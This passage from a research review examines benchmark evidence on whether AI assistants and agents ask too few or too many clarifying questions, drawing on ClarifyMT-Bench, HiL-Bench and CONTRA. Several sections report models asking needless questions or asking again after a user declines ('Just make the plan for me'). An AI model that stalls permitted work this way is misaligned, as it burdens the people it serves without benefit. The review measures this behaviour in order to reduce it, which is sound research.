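| Trivia: clarify everything | 59.8% | 4.20 | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
| Trivia: optimised prompt | 64.7% | 2.10 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |
| Databases: none | 66.2% | 1.84 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 36.0% |
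| Databases: clarify everything | 61.7% | 3.33 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 1.64 | 17.4% |
| Databases: optimised prompt | 68.7% | 2.00 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 44.8% |
| Charts: none | 69.5% | 1.83 | 1.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 19.9% |
| Charts: clarify everything | 70.1% | 2.30 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 29.6% |
| Charts: optimised prompt | 69.3% | 2.05 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 32.0% |

On trivia, telling the model to clarify everything cut incorrect assumptions by about two thirds, but the model then repeated itself almost twice per conversation. Conversations more than doubled in length, and the share of clean conversations fell from 31.8% to 24.6%. Accuracy fell by less than 4 points, but it is a poor measure of the difference because the simulated user corrects wrong guesses, so a model that guesses badly at first can still reach the right answer.

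On charts, the same instruction raised the clean share from 19.9% to 29.6%. GPT-5.4 made more incorrect assumptions there by default, so asking could prevent more mistakes. There was also less to ask about, because the table's columns limit what a chart request can mean, while a trivia question has few such limits. Whether an instruction to ask helps therefore depends on the task, even for a single model.

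Two methods that let the model decide when to ask made less difference. In one, the model first considers whether it needs a follow-up question. In the other, it samples several interpretations of the request and asks the user a question if they vary enough. On trivia, their clean shares were 30.3% and 29.6%, slightly below the share with no instruction. On charts, they were 26.0% and 20.6%.

To write the optimised prompt, Dutta and colleagues collected 600 conversations, half from the model with no guidance and half from the model told to clarify everything. They had GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, look for recurring mistakes and revise the prompt to prevent them. They then repeated the process with the conversations in reverse order and kept only the instructions that appeared in both versions.

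The resulting prompt has eight rules, some encouraging questions and others limiting them. The model should not assume the best-known reading when a less common one is possible, and it should respect every constraint in the query. But it should follow well-established conventions without asking, accept each reply as final, and put all its questions in one message. This last rule reduces the number of turns, though the user still has to answer every question.

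This prompt gave the highest clean share on all three tests. On charts, it beat the instruction to clarify everything by only 2.4 points. That lead could be due to chance, because the clean share had an average standard deviation of 2.8 points across five repeated runs. The gains of 7.7 to 12.1 points over no instruction are more convincing.

Those gains look smaller when the mistakes are added up. On trivia, the total per conversation was 0.95 with no instruction and 0.94 with the optimised prompt, and on charts it was 1.16 in both cases. The optimised prompt replaced some wrong guesses with needless questions and left more conversations free of mistakes. Whether users are better off depends on how they weigh needless questions against wrong guesses, and Dutta and colleagues caution that the three counts are not directly comparable. The share of conversations without mistakes is also an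 imperfect measure, since a conversation with one irrelevant question counts the same as one with ten.

### What the test leaves out

Dutta and colleagues include only ambiguous requests in their test, so it can detect needless questions about those requests but not about clear ones.

The omission matters particularly for the optimised prompt, which also begins by stating that the queries are ambiguous. This is true of every query in the test but not of everything people ask an assistant. On a clear request, the statement could lead a model to look for an ambiguity that isn't there, although the rule against asking about anything the query already specifies might prevent this. The statement also complicates the comparison with the model given no guidance, which had to recognise the ambiguity for itself. Some of the improvement may come from telling the model that the queries are ambiguous,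 not from the rules about how to ask.

Clear questions were available, since *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) used a sample of AmbigQA with 425 of them and 575 ambiguous ones. Running the three prompts on clear questions too would show whether the optimised prompt raises the false-alarm rate. Ta and colleagues also left out clear requests, keeping only questions whose ambiguity a competent assistant could recognise from the wording.

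Both tests also give every interpretation equal weight. On AmbigQA, a model that immediately answers with one interpretation of each question can satisfy at most 31% of the simulated users, even if nearly all real users mean the one it chose. An assistant that picks the most likely interpretation will be right more often with real users than in these tests, so equal weighting makes guessing look worse and asking look more useful than they are. But equal weighting also shows whether a model can serve users who mean something less common, which an average over real requests could hide.

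The test also gives no credit for listing several answers. Dutta and colleagues excluded such replies because they wanted to measure how efficiently conversations reach one intended answer. They treat a list as a series of separate guesses, so a reply giving the Louisville totals for both the men's and women's teams would include an incorrect assumption.

### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

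The simulated user in this test never gets annoyed, so needless questions affect the counts but don't make it give shorter answers or abandon the task. Dutta and colleagues say they wanted a controlled experiment and did not try to imitate real people. They also acknowledge that the three counts may not capture how dissatisfied a real user would be.

Restricting the simulated user to P makes the test easier to repeat. Dutta and colleagues compared it with an ordinary simulated user, a language model with the same preferences and a general instruction to act like a person. When they replaced GPT-5 with the smaller model Phi-4 in the user's role, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 63% to 45% with the ordinary user but stayed at about 62% with the restricted one. The restricted user also gave away hints or answers less often.

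Other tests include less helpful users. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) has six types of user, including one who contradicts themselves and one who refuses to clarify and may urge the model to proceed. When Ta and colleagues switched from a cooperative user to a vague one, Qwen 3.5 Flash took 2.0 turns instead of 1.1, and its success rate fell from 71% to 67%. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that their main findings still held when they tested REVOIR with an inattentive user, who brushed off a fifth of clarifying questions with replies such as "I don't remember exactly."

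M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, simulate users who stop answering. Their assistant asks users about the picture they want before writing a prompt for an image generator. If it can ask up to B questions, the probability that the user has stopped answering by question b is (b/B)^1.5. With a limit of ten, that probability is 35% by the fifth question and 72% by the eighth. The formula doesn't include what the questions are about, so a useful question uses up as much patience as a needless one, whereas a real user might answer six good questions but leave after two foolish ones.

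M R and colleagues trained one version of the assistant with these impatient users and another with patient users, who answered everything. When they tested both with impatient users, the patient-trained version recovered slightly more of the missing details (69.1% versus 65.9% when the number of questions was fixed in advance). They also tested the patient-trained version with 76 people, who could stop answering whenever they liked. It helped them match a reference image better than the original model did, and with fewer questions. Training with unrealistically patient users can still produce an assistant that works better with real ones.

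The evidence is less favourable for customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play airline and retail customers in the 165 tasks of τ-bench, a test that normally uses a simulated customer. They compared these conversations with those of 31 language models playing the same role. The best model scored 76.0 out of 100 for resemblance to the human participants, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

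The customers simulated by GPT-4o were more polite than people, who were more likely to use accusatory language. The simulated customers also gave more information at once. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. When the agent asked one participant for a name and postcode, the participant typed only those. GPT-4o answered the same request in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number.

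*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found a similar pattern. Real users' first messages contained 56% of what they wanted, while those from language models prompted to act as users contained much more. Real users were also about 40% more concise than any simulator, including UserLM-2.0, which came closest to them in how it spread information over the conversation.

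These differences bias measurements of over-asking in opposite directions. A simulated user that gives more details at the start leaves less for the assistant to ask about, so a test may understate how many questions real users would need to answer. A simulated user that never loses patience makes each question seem less of a burden than it is. The relative size of the two biases probably varies from one test to another.

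Results also depend on which language model plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o as the agent for all the retail tasks in τ-bench. GPT-4o succeeded in 67.0% of the tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A gap this large could easily hide or exaggerate the effect of changing the agent's policy on asking questions.

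On 18 of these tasks, the agent's success rates with American participants and with simulated users differed by an average of 15.1 percentage points across difficulty levels. Success with simulated users was too low on the hardest tasks and too high on moderately difficult ones. The average gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A policy tuned on simulated users may therefore suit some groups better than others.

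Simulated users may be more reliable for ranking assistants than for predicting exact success rates. *SimulatorArena* (2025) compared simulated users' ratings with human ratings on 909 math tutoring and document writing conversations. When the simulated users had profiles of a person's background and writing style, the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings was about 0.7, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

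Giving simulated users human traits does not always make them more realistic. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. It became less polite and gave away less at the start, as intended, but it expressed too much uncertainty and no more emotion than before. Its overall score for resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check that the ranking of agents holds. They also measured over-asking directly by surveying participants on whether the agent had asked too few clarifying questions, too many, or about the right number.

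## Do chat assistants ask too much or too little by default?

Chat assistants mostly ask too little by default. In tests, they usually answered ambiguous requests without asking for clarification, although some models from mid-2025 asked far more often. One test also included clear requests, and the models, which are now old, rarely asked needless questions about them. The evidence therefore does not show that over-asking is common by default. Over-asking does occur after a user has already answered a question or declined to, and in some products that ask questions as a routine step.

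### Requests with something missing

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours that help people stay in control of their decisions, including asking clarifying questions. To test whether models ask them, GPT-4.1 wrote 500 requests, each missing a crucial fact. In one, someone visiting a new city asks where to eat authentic local food on about $100 a day, but doesn't name the city.

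OpenAI's o3 graded each reply out of 10. A reply with no clarifying question scored zero. Otherwise, it lost four points if its questions did not target the most important missing fact, three if they were hard to understand, and two if it didn't explain why the information was needed.

The average score was 24.2%, and 12 of the 25 models scored below 10%. The four newest scored between 62% and 81%. Scores rose unevenly, as the table shows.

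| Model | Release of the tested version | Score for asking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | June 2024 | 1.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | October 2024 | 66.9% |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 0.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 31.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 10.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 35.3% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 4.3% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 78.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 62.2% |
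| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 77.9% |
| GPT-5 with thinking | August 2025 | 81.4% |

These scores give only bounds on how often each model asked a question. A reply without a question scores 0, and one with a question scores at least 1 out of 10. GPT-4o therefore asked on at most 4% of the requests, and GPT-5 with thinking asked on at least 81%.

The test can't show whether the newest models ask too much, because it includes no clear requests. The grader might deduct four points if a reply added an off-target question to a useful one, but the rubric has no separate penalty for needless questions. Newer models may score higher because they are better at noticing missing information, or just because they are more inclined to ask questions.

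A low score doesn't always mean the assistant guessed needlessly, either. In another example, someone with a $500 budget has shut off the water after a leak, but the leak still seems active. Telling them to call a plumber without asking anything could be useful, but that reply would score zero. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that experienced users may know their request is ambiguous and prefer an immediate answer based on assumptions.

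A model's default can also change easily. Adding almost anything to the request, even a word limit, made the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet score much lower. In a follow-up with nine models from 2026, Sturgeon and colleagues compared a system prompt about supporting the user's autonomy with one that discouraged unnecessary follow-up questions. All nine models scored higher for asking with the first prompt, by 5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 22 for Claude Opus 4.8. The follow-up gives default scores only as averages over all six behaviours, so it doesn't show how often these newer models ask without such instructions.

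### Recognising ambiguity but answering anyway

A model may fail to ask because it doesn't notice the ambiguity, or because it notices and answers anyway. *Knowing but Not Showing* separates these causes by having ten models answer a set of trivia questions and, separately, judge whether each question was ambiguous.

When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most models correctly identified the ambiguous ones, often 60–80% of them. GPT-4 was an exception, recognising only 15–27% of the ambiguous questions but about 90% of the clear ones. When answering questions, the models almost never asked for clarification. The Claude models asked most often, but only on about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

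The sample includes clear questions, so it is a rare test of whether models ask for clarification unnecessarily. The models seldom did, and most almost never did when they also received relevant Wikipedia passages.

Most models were noticeably worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones, because they tended to see ambiguity where there was none. A model that asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous would catch more real ambiguities, but it would also ask many needless questions.

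The Wikipedia passages made the models less likely to ask about ambiguous questions too. An article about a film can't show which version someone has in mind, so the models still had reason to ask. The passages improved accuracy on both kinds of question without making the models better at recognising ambiguity. *Knowing but Not Showing* suggests that models treat supporting text as a sign that a question is answerable.

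Models also differed from people in why they labeled a question ambiguous. They were more likely to cite several people or things sharing a name, and less likely to cite uncertainty about how much detail the question called for. For example, "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could call for a continent, a front or a single battle. A model that mainly checks for shared names could miss this kind of ambiguity.

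This test doesn't fully measure default behaviour, because the models were told to answer each question directly. The models are also old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest.

In a newer study by Dutta and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 behaved much like GPT-5.4 when given no guidance about ambiguity. On trivia, it made 0.88 incorrect assumptions per conversation, but asked only 0.05 repeated questions and 0.02 irrelevant ones. It made 0.89 incorrect assumptions on database requests and 1.17 on chart requests, and its needless questions rounded to zero on both. Two smaller models, Phi-4 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, also guessed far more often than they asked needless questions.

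None of these tests covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which researchers have tested as agents. Agents may behave differently from chat assistants. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question without prompting in 52% of sessions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 23%.

### After the user has replied

An assistant that asks too little at first can still ask too much later. *ClarifyMT-Bench* tests this with six versions of a conversation for each of 1,020 ambiguous requests. In each version, a different type of simulated user replies to the assistant's clarifying question. One answers precisely, one declines to clarify, one is vague, one changes the subject, one contradicts themselves and one gets a fact wrong.

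At each turn, the model must either ask or answer. Asking counts as correct on the first turn because every request is ambiguous. On the second turn, answering is correct after a precise reply or a refusal, and asking again is correct after the other four kinds of reply. The table shows error rates calculated from the published accuracies, and its last column averages the rates for the four unhelpful types of user.

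| Model | Answered the first request without asking | Asked again after a precise reply | Asked again after a refusal | Answered after an unhelpful reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 22% | 31% | 59% | 19% |
| o3 | 28% | 44% | 44% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11% | 51% | 86% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25% | 63% | 64% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13% | 3% | 27% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21% | 6% | 40% | 26% |
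| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 52% | 56% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17% | 30% | 61% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 30% | 69% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15% | 32% | 51% | 26% |

*ClarifyMT-Bench* concludes that models consistently answer too early. This fits the results for the first turn, where answering early is the only possible mistake. It also fits the results for Qwen2.5 7B, which usually asked one question and then, even when the reply hadn't helped, answered more than half the time.

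On the second turn, however, six of the ten models made more mistakes by asking again than by answering too early, even though asking again was wrong in only a third of the conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely accepted an unhelpful reply, but they also kept questioning users who had given a precise one. They seem to have been more willing to ask in general, rather than better at judging when to stop.

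The clearest examples of over-asking are questions that come after a user declines to give details. In the sample conversation, a user asks for a three-day trip plan and answers a question with "Just make the plan for me. Anything is fine." Another question at that point ignores the reply. Questions after a precise reply are harder to judge, because the test doesn't list which facts each request needs. One user gives a destination, dates, a budget and an interest in temples, but an assistant might still reasonably ask where they are travelling from.

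These rates also aren't defaults, because the prompt told each model to decide whether to ask or answer and to begin its reply with a phrase announcing the choice. This probably encouraged asking. GPT-4.1 asked a clarifying question in response to about 78% of the first requests here, compared with no more than about 5% of the ambiguous trivia questions in *Knowing but Not Showing*. The requests also differed, so the prompt may not explain the whole gap.

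### How often people ask

An assistant that seldom asks questions is not necessarily at fault, since people also let a lot of ambiguity pass. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) examines 100 conversations in which one person told another how to build a structure in the video game Minecraft. Clarifying questions made up 3.1% of the utterances, although 77% of the conversations contained at least one.

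Most of these questions were about the task, such as what colour the blocks should be or which way they should face. The builders asked nothing about 16 ambiguous references to objects, such as "the red end" of a row of blocks. They usually guessed, and often checked afterwards with a question like "like that?"

Guessing sometimes created extra work. One builder misunderstood "the previous one" and had to correct the structure. Given the same conversation, a language model asked which of two places the speaker meant. Across the 16 ambiguous references, Llama 3.3 70B asked five relevant questions and the smaller models each asked zero to three. But their instructions required a question if anything was potentially unclear, so these results don't show that models ask more than people by default.

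Misplaced blocks in a building game are also easy to move, so how often players ask questions is a poor guide to how often an assistant should ask before taking an irreversible step.

People are also inconsistent about when they ask clarifying questions. In *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time*, Testoni and Fernández (2024) examined conversations in which one person described a picture and another recreated it with clip art. In 2,274 opening instructions, the describer mentioned an object without giving its size. The other person asked a clarifying question 23% of the time, but only 27% of those questions were about size, so only about 6% of the instructions led to a question about the missing size.

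People asked more questions when the location was missing. Of 240 opening instructions that left it out, 49% led to a clarifying question, and 48% of those questions were about location, so people asked for the location after about 24% of the instructions. Some of the others may have guessed, while some may have expected the describer to supply it later.

Testoni and Fernández then checked whether people asked questions when a small neural network trained to do the same drawing task was uncertain. The network's uncertainty predicted people's questions only slightly better than chance. Ranking turns by that uncertainty gave an average precision of 0.19, compared with 0.14 for a random ranking. Average precision measures how well a ranking places the turns where people asked above the others.

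Training a model to ask whenever a person would ask may teach it to ask at the wrong times, because the person may have information the model lacks or be willing to take a risk. When Testoni and Fernández had the network ask based on its own uncertainty, it recreated the pictures better than a version that learned from people when to ask. Their network was much simpler than a chat assistant, but the problem could also affect language models that have different information from the people they imitate.

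### Questions that get no useful answer

A model that rarely asks questions can still ask bad ones. In *Clarify-Then-Search*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested which questions models choose when they have to ask. They took 518 queries based on real searches on Baidu, a Chinese search engine, and removed details such as the time or place. Seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, saw only the shortened queries and had to ask one, two or three questions about each.

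A simulated user answered questions based on the full query, replying "unknown" when the query didn't specify an answer. Another model used the answers to rewrite the query, and a search agent then ran the search. Huang and colleagues scored the result from 0 to 100 based on how much of the important information found with the full query it recovered.

When limited to one question, the models asked about region in 14% (Kimi K2) to 50% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of cases. Depending on the model, the answer was "unknown" for 75% to 87% of questions that asked only about region, compared with 60% to 70% of all questions.

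When DeepSeek-V3.2 asked only about region, it got the answer "unknown" 81% of the time, compared with 48% for its other questions. Asking about region less often might have helped it, but that alone wouldn't solve the problem, because Kimi K2 asked the fewest region questions and still got "unknown" for 67% of all its questions.

In an example from Ta and colleagues, a request could refer to either a male or a female contestant, so asking about gender would show which one the user meant. A question about location can sound sensible without helping the assistant tell the possible meanings of a request apart.

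Asking one question still improved the search results in Huang and colleagues' test. The average score rose from 19.4 without any questions to between 22.5 and 26.5 with one, depending on the model. Further questions helped some models more than others. ERNIE 4.5 Turbo improved from 23.5 with one question to 28.3 with three, while GPT-5.2 went from 26.5 to 26.3. The share of GPT-5.2's conversations in which its questions yielded no information fell from 62% to 19%, but the added facts didn't improve its search results on average.

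These figures don't measure how often the models would ask about region by default, because the test required them to ask and the prompt named region as an example of what might be unclear. The simulated user may also make the questions look less useful than they are. A real person searching for a service may have a city in mind and could answer immediately, but the simulated user would say "unknown" because the city wasn't in the query.

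### Products that ask as a routine

Some over-asking comes from product design rather than a model's default behaviour. The best-known example is deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes a long report. In an early TechRadar review, *I can get answers from ChatGPT*, the reviewer asked both deep research and ordinary ChatGPT, "What should I consider when buying a new TV?" Ordinary ChatGPT gave a short list that included screen size, resolution and display type. Deep research asked what the reviewer called "its usual extra questions" about what mattered to them, then took six minutes to produce a report.

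The questions would make sense if the user were choosing a particular television, since the best choice depends on the buyer's budget and room. They seem less necessary when the user asks what to consider, which the ordinary assistant could answer without knowing anything about the buyer. But a six-minute search on the wrong subject wastes more time than a bad chat reply, so asking is easier to justify for deep research. An assistant that asked before every report would still ask needless questions whenever the request was clear.

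OpenAI's current instructions, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, describe a less rigid process in which the tool "may ask clarifying questions" before it starts and users can review and edit its research plan. A plan lets users correct a mistaken assumption without answering a series of questions, although they still have to read it.

User complaints about over-asking also predate deep research. Sturgeon and colleagues cite a 2024 post in which a user asked whether others had noticed Claude "asking too many clarifying questions" when told to correct code. The post and the TechRadar review show that the behaviour annoyed some users, but not how often it happened.

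## Do agents ask about things they could find out themselves?

Agents sometimes ask about things they could look up, but in most tests they more often fail to ask about things only the user knows. How many needless questions they ask depends on the model, its instructions and the software around it. In one comparison of two coding agents running the same language model, one asked questions on 5% of the tasks that left nothing unclear, and the other on 32.5%.

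### Looking before asking

Many questions that would be reasonable in a chat are unnecessary from an agent, because it can open files, search code and query databases to find the answers. Asking for consent is an exception, because only the user can grant permission.

An agent that looks through the data first also finds ambiguities that the request doesn't show. For example, a request to filter schools by their overall rating seems clear until the agent opens the database and finds seven similar rating columns. An agent that asks all its questions before starting will ask some that the files could answer and miss others that only come up during the work.

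In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent misses this way. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 database tasks with missing facts and let it question a simulated user. The model asked about 61% of the missing facts when it could inspect the database and its documentation, and 11% when it had only the task description. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which often appear in the description itself.

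Looking things up can also make an agent overconfident. In the same tests, confusing column names and distracting documentation led agents to settle on the wrong table or definition. In one run, GPT-5.4 used a column called economic_resilience to represent "stable economic conditions", even though the column was listed in the documentation as missing from the production database. Similarly, in the trivia test described earlier, relevant Wikipedia passages made chat models less likely to ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous.

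Asking first makes more sense when there is little to inspect. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests agents that build new software for a simulated client. The agent reads whatever the client supplies and asks about unclear or missing requirements before starting development. Its instructions require it to ask about certain details, such as the program's inputs and outputs, so the test doesn't show what it would ask without that requirement.

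### How HiL-Bench scores questions

HiL-Bench, the test that Trinh and colleagues built at the AI data company Scale AI, has 300 tasks drawn from two existing tests. Half are coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and half are database tasks from BIRD. Annotators planted three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in all. Of these, 42% are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous instructions, and 22% are contradictions, such as a question about northern California schools that names southern ones.

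The information missing from a task must be impossible to find in the files and too hard to guess. Common defaults, such as three retries after an error, don't qualify, because an experienced developer could guess them. The task must also be impossible to complete correctly without the missing information. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if their reference models solved it at most 5% of the time without asking, and at least one model nearly always solved it once it had all the missing information.

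The agent asks questions through a tool called ask_human, which uses the language model Llama 3.3 70B to compare each question with a list of the planted gaps. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". The tool is therefore designed to treat any question the agent could have answered from the files as irrelevant.

The main score, Ask-F1, combines two rates:

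question precision = questions that target a gap ÷ all questions asked

recall = gaps resolved ÷ all gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low whenever either rate is low. Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 4 ÷ 50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1 is then 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 ÷ 0.88, or about 14.5%. An ordinary average would give it 44%, so under that measure an agent could score fairly well just by asking a lot.

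If each useful question resolves one gap, the formula simplifies to twice the number of gaps resolved, divided by the number of questions plus the number of gaps. In the example, that is 8 ÷ 55, or 14.5%. Another question raises the expected score if its chance of resolving a gap is more than half the current Ask-F1. At 14.5%, a question with an 8% chance is enough to raise the expected score, but at 58% the chance has to be above 29%. This threshold depends on how well the agent has done so far, not on how much the user minds being asked.

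### How the models did

The table gives the results for four models from early 2026. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The number of off-target questions can be calculated from the number of questions and the precision.

| Tasks and model | Questions per task | Off-target questions per task | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | Solved with all facts supplied | Solved when the agent had to ask |
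|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases: Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 54.3% | 61.2% | 57.5% | 90.7% | 39.3% |
| Databases: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.6 | 4.3 | 35.6% | 59.2% | 44.5% | 88.7% | 35.3% |
| Databases: GPT-5.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 54.3% | 22.7% | 32.1% | 86.0% | 17.3% |
| Databases: GPT-5.3-Codex | 1.0 | 0.4 | 55.3% | 14.0% | 22.3% | 86.0% | 5.3% |
| Coding: Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 26.3% | 34.6% | 29.9% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
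| Coding: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.7 | 1.4 | 47.5% | 36.2% | 41.1% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Coding: GPT-5.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 52.3% | 27.0% | 35.6% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Coding: GPT-5.3-Codex | 1.5 | 0.7 | 56.5% | 23.5% | 33.2% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found about the same share of the gaps, but Gemini asked twice as many off-target questions. GPT-5.4 was as precise as Claude but found fewer than a quarter of the gaps. On coding tasks, Claude was the least precise of the four models, and almost three-quarters of its questions were off-target. The same model can therefore ask fairly good questions in one kind of work and poor ones in another.

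The GPT models asked few questions, but they weren't much more selective. Nearly half of their questions were off target, although this came to less than one off-target question per task.

Precision doesn't show how often agents ask about things they could look up, because the tool gives the same reply to a question the files could answer, a question that is too broad or vague, and a sensible question about a gap nobody planted. The tool also credits a question about two gaps with only one. In a check against human judgments, Llama missed about 9% of the valid questions.

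The prompt also tells agents that a knowledgeable person is available and that they should ask when they can't resolve something from the files. Even so, the models missed most of the gaps in coding tasks.

GPT-5.5 was the most balanced of the ten models in the full comparison, with 53% precision and 53% recall across both kinds of task. Newer models solve far more of the tasks. By December 2026, the live ranking in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* had Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3. These scores appear to be success rates, because GPT-5.4's score of 9.7 is close to the 9% of tasks it solved in the original results and far from its Ask-F1 of 34%. However, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 24% to 38.3, so the ranking isn't fully comparable with the earlier figures.

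The tasks require the agent to resolve every gap, so the best new models must be finding many more gaps. But we can't tell from a success rate whether they ask better questions or just more.

### What Ask-F1 leaves out

Ask-F1 gives equal weight to missed gaps and wasted questions. Suppose a task has four gaps. One agent asks two questions and resolves two gaps, while another asks eight questions and resolves all four. Both score 67%, but only the second agent can complete the task. Most users would probably accept four wasted questions to get a correct result, unless answering was very inconvenient. If wrong guesses were easy to correct, they might prefer the agent that asked fewer questions.

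HiL-Bench also gives no false-alarm rate. Trinh and colleagues ran the models with all the missing facts supplied, but reported question counts only for the tasks where facts were missing.

Several earlier metrics penalised over-asking, although Trinh and colleagues write that none did. The adjusted accuracy metric from 2022, described earlier, reduced the credit for a correct answer that followed a needless question. *When and What to Ask* (2026), which appeared two months before HiL-Bench, measures how often a model asks at least one unnecessary question after it has all the information it needs. On another set of tasks, it measures how often a model answers clear requests without asking.

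In *Learning to Ask*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) counted needless questions from agents that use tools. They altered 200 clear instructions so that each lacked a detail, could be read in several ways, contained an error, or required something the tools couldn't do. A program compared each question the agent asked with the one the agent should have asked. If the two were similar enough, the program supplied the answer. Otherwise, it counted the question as redundant.

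The prompt told agents to check whether they had everything they needed before using a tool. With this prompt, a GPT-4 agent that reasoned step by step asked on average 0.16 redundant questions per task when a detail was missing, 0.20 when the instruction could be read in several ways, and 0.36 when it contained an error. Gemini 1.5, using a search method that tries many courses of action and backtracks, asked 5.34, 9.08 and 1.94 in the same three cases.

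The search method probably explains much of that difference. With step-by-step reasoning, Gemini took about 6 actions per task when a detail was missing and asked only 0.42 redundant questions. With the search method, it took about 445 actions, so it had many more opportunities to ask. An agent that explores several approaches could avoid some redundant questions by keeping one record of the user's answers for all of them.

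Wang and colleagues also tried their prompt on clear instructions. The agents' accuracy changed little, but the published results don't include how many questions the agents asked, so this check doesn't rule out over-asking.

### Asking when nothing is missing

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, does include clear tasks. It used 419 coding tasks with missing requirements and 80 complete ones, and allowed up to five questions on each. It compared its own method, also called CONTRA, with Claude Code and OpenHands, two programs that let a language model work on code. All three ran the same model, Qwen3.8-27B.

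| Program | Asked on clear tasks | Question precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.0% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| OpenHands | 32.5% | 14.3% | 8.4% |
| CONTRA | 5.0% | 19.1% | 20.7% |

OpenHands asked questions on 26 of the 80 clear tasks and Claude Code on 4. OpenHands found only slightly more of the missing requirements, so its extra questions brought little benefit. Both programs missed more than 90% of what they should have asked about. They used the same model, so the difference in how often they asked must come from the instructions and tools each program gives it.

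CONTRA shows that an agent can use its tools to check whether a question is worth asking, as well as to look for the answer. It first generates a broad list of questions, each with two plausible answers. It discards questions that don't concern the program's required behaviour. It also discards those that the requirements already answer, but it has to cite the text that answers them. For each remaining question, it writes three programs based on each answer and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if, on at least one input, at least two of the three programs for each answer agree on a result and that result differs between the two answers.

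This directly tests whether the user's answer would change the outcome. Running three programs for each answer makes it less likely that a bug in one will be mistaken for a difference in meaning. Before asking each question, CONTRA also checks whether the user's earlier replies have made it unnecessary.

With GPT-5-mini, 36.2% of CONTRA's questions targeted a missing requirement. That share fell to 26.5% without the check for questions the requirements already answer, a larger drop than from removing the relevance check (to 31.3%) or the comparison of programs (to 28.0%). So when the model generates many possible questions, a large share of the needless ones are about things it has already read. Removing the comparison of programs also raised recall from 34.6% to 38.9%, so the comparison discards some useful questions.

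Finding more of the missing requirements improved the finished programs only slightly. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 asked about 15% of the missing requirements and solved 62.5% of the incomplete tasks. With CONTRA, it asked about 37% and solved 64.6%. The model may often have guessed correctly, failed to use the answers, or missed details that the tests didn't check. If passing those tests was all that mattered, many of the extra questions would not have been worth much of a developer's time.

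The contrast with HiL-Bench comes partly from how Trinh and colleagues chose its tasks. They excluded gaps that models could fill by guessing, so an agent that doesn't ask almost always fails. HiL-Bench shows what agents do when they need to ask a question, but not how often they need to in ordinary coding.

### Details an agent can work out

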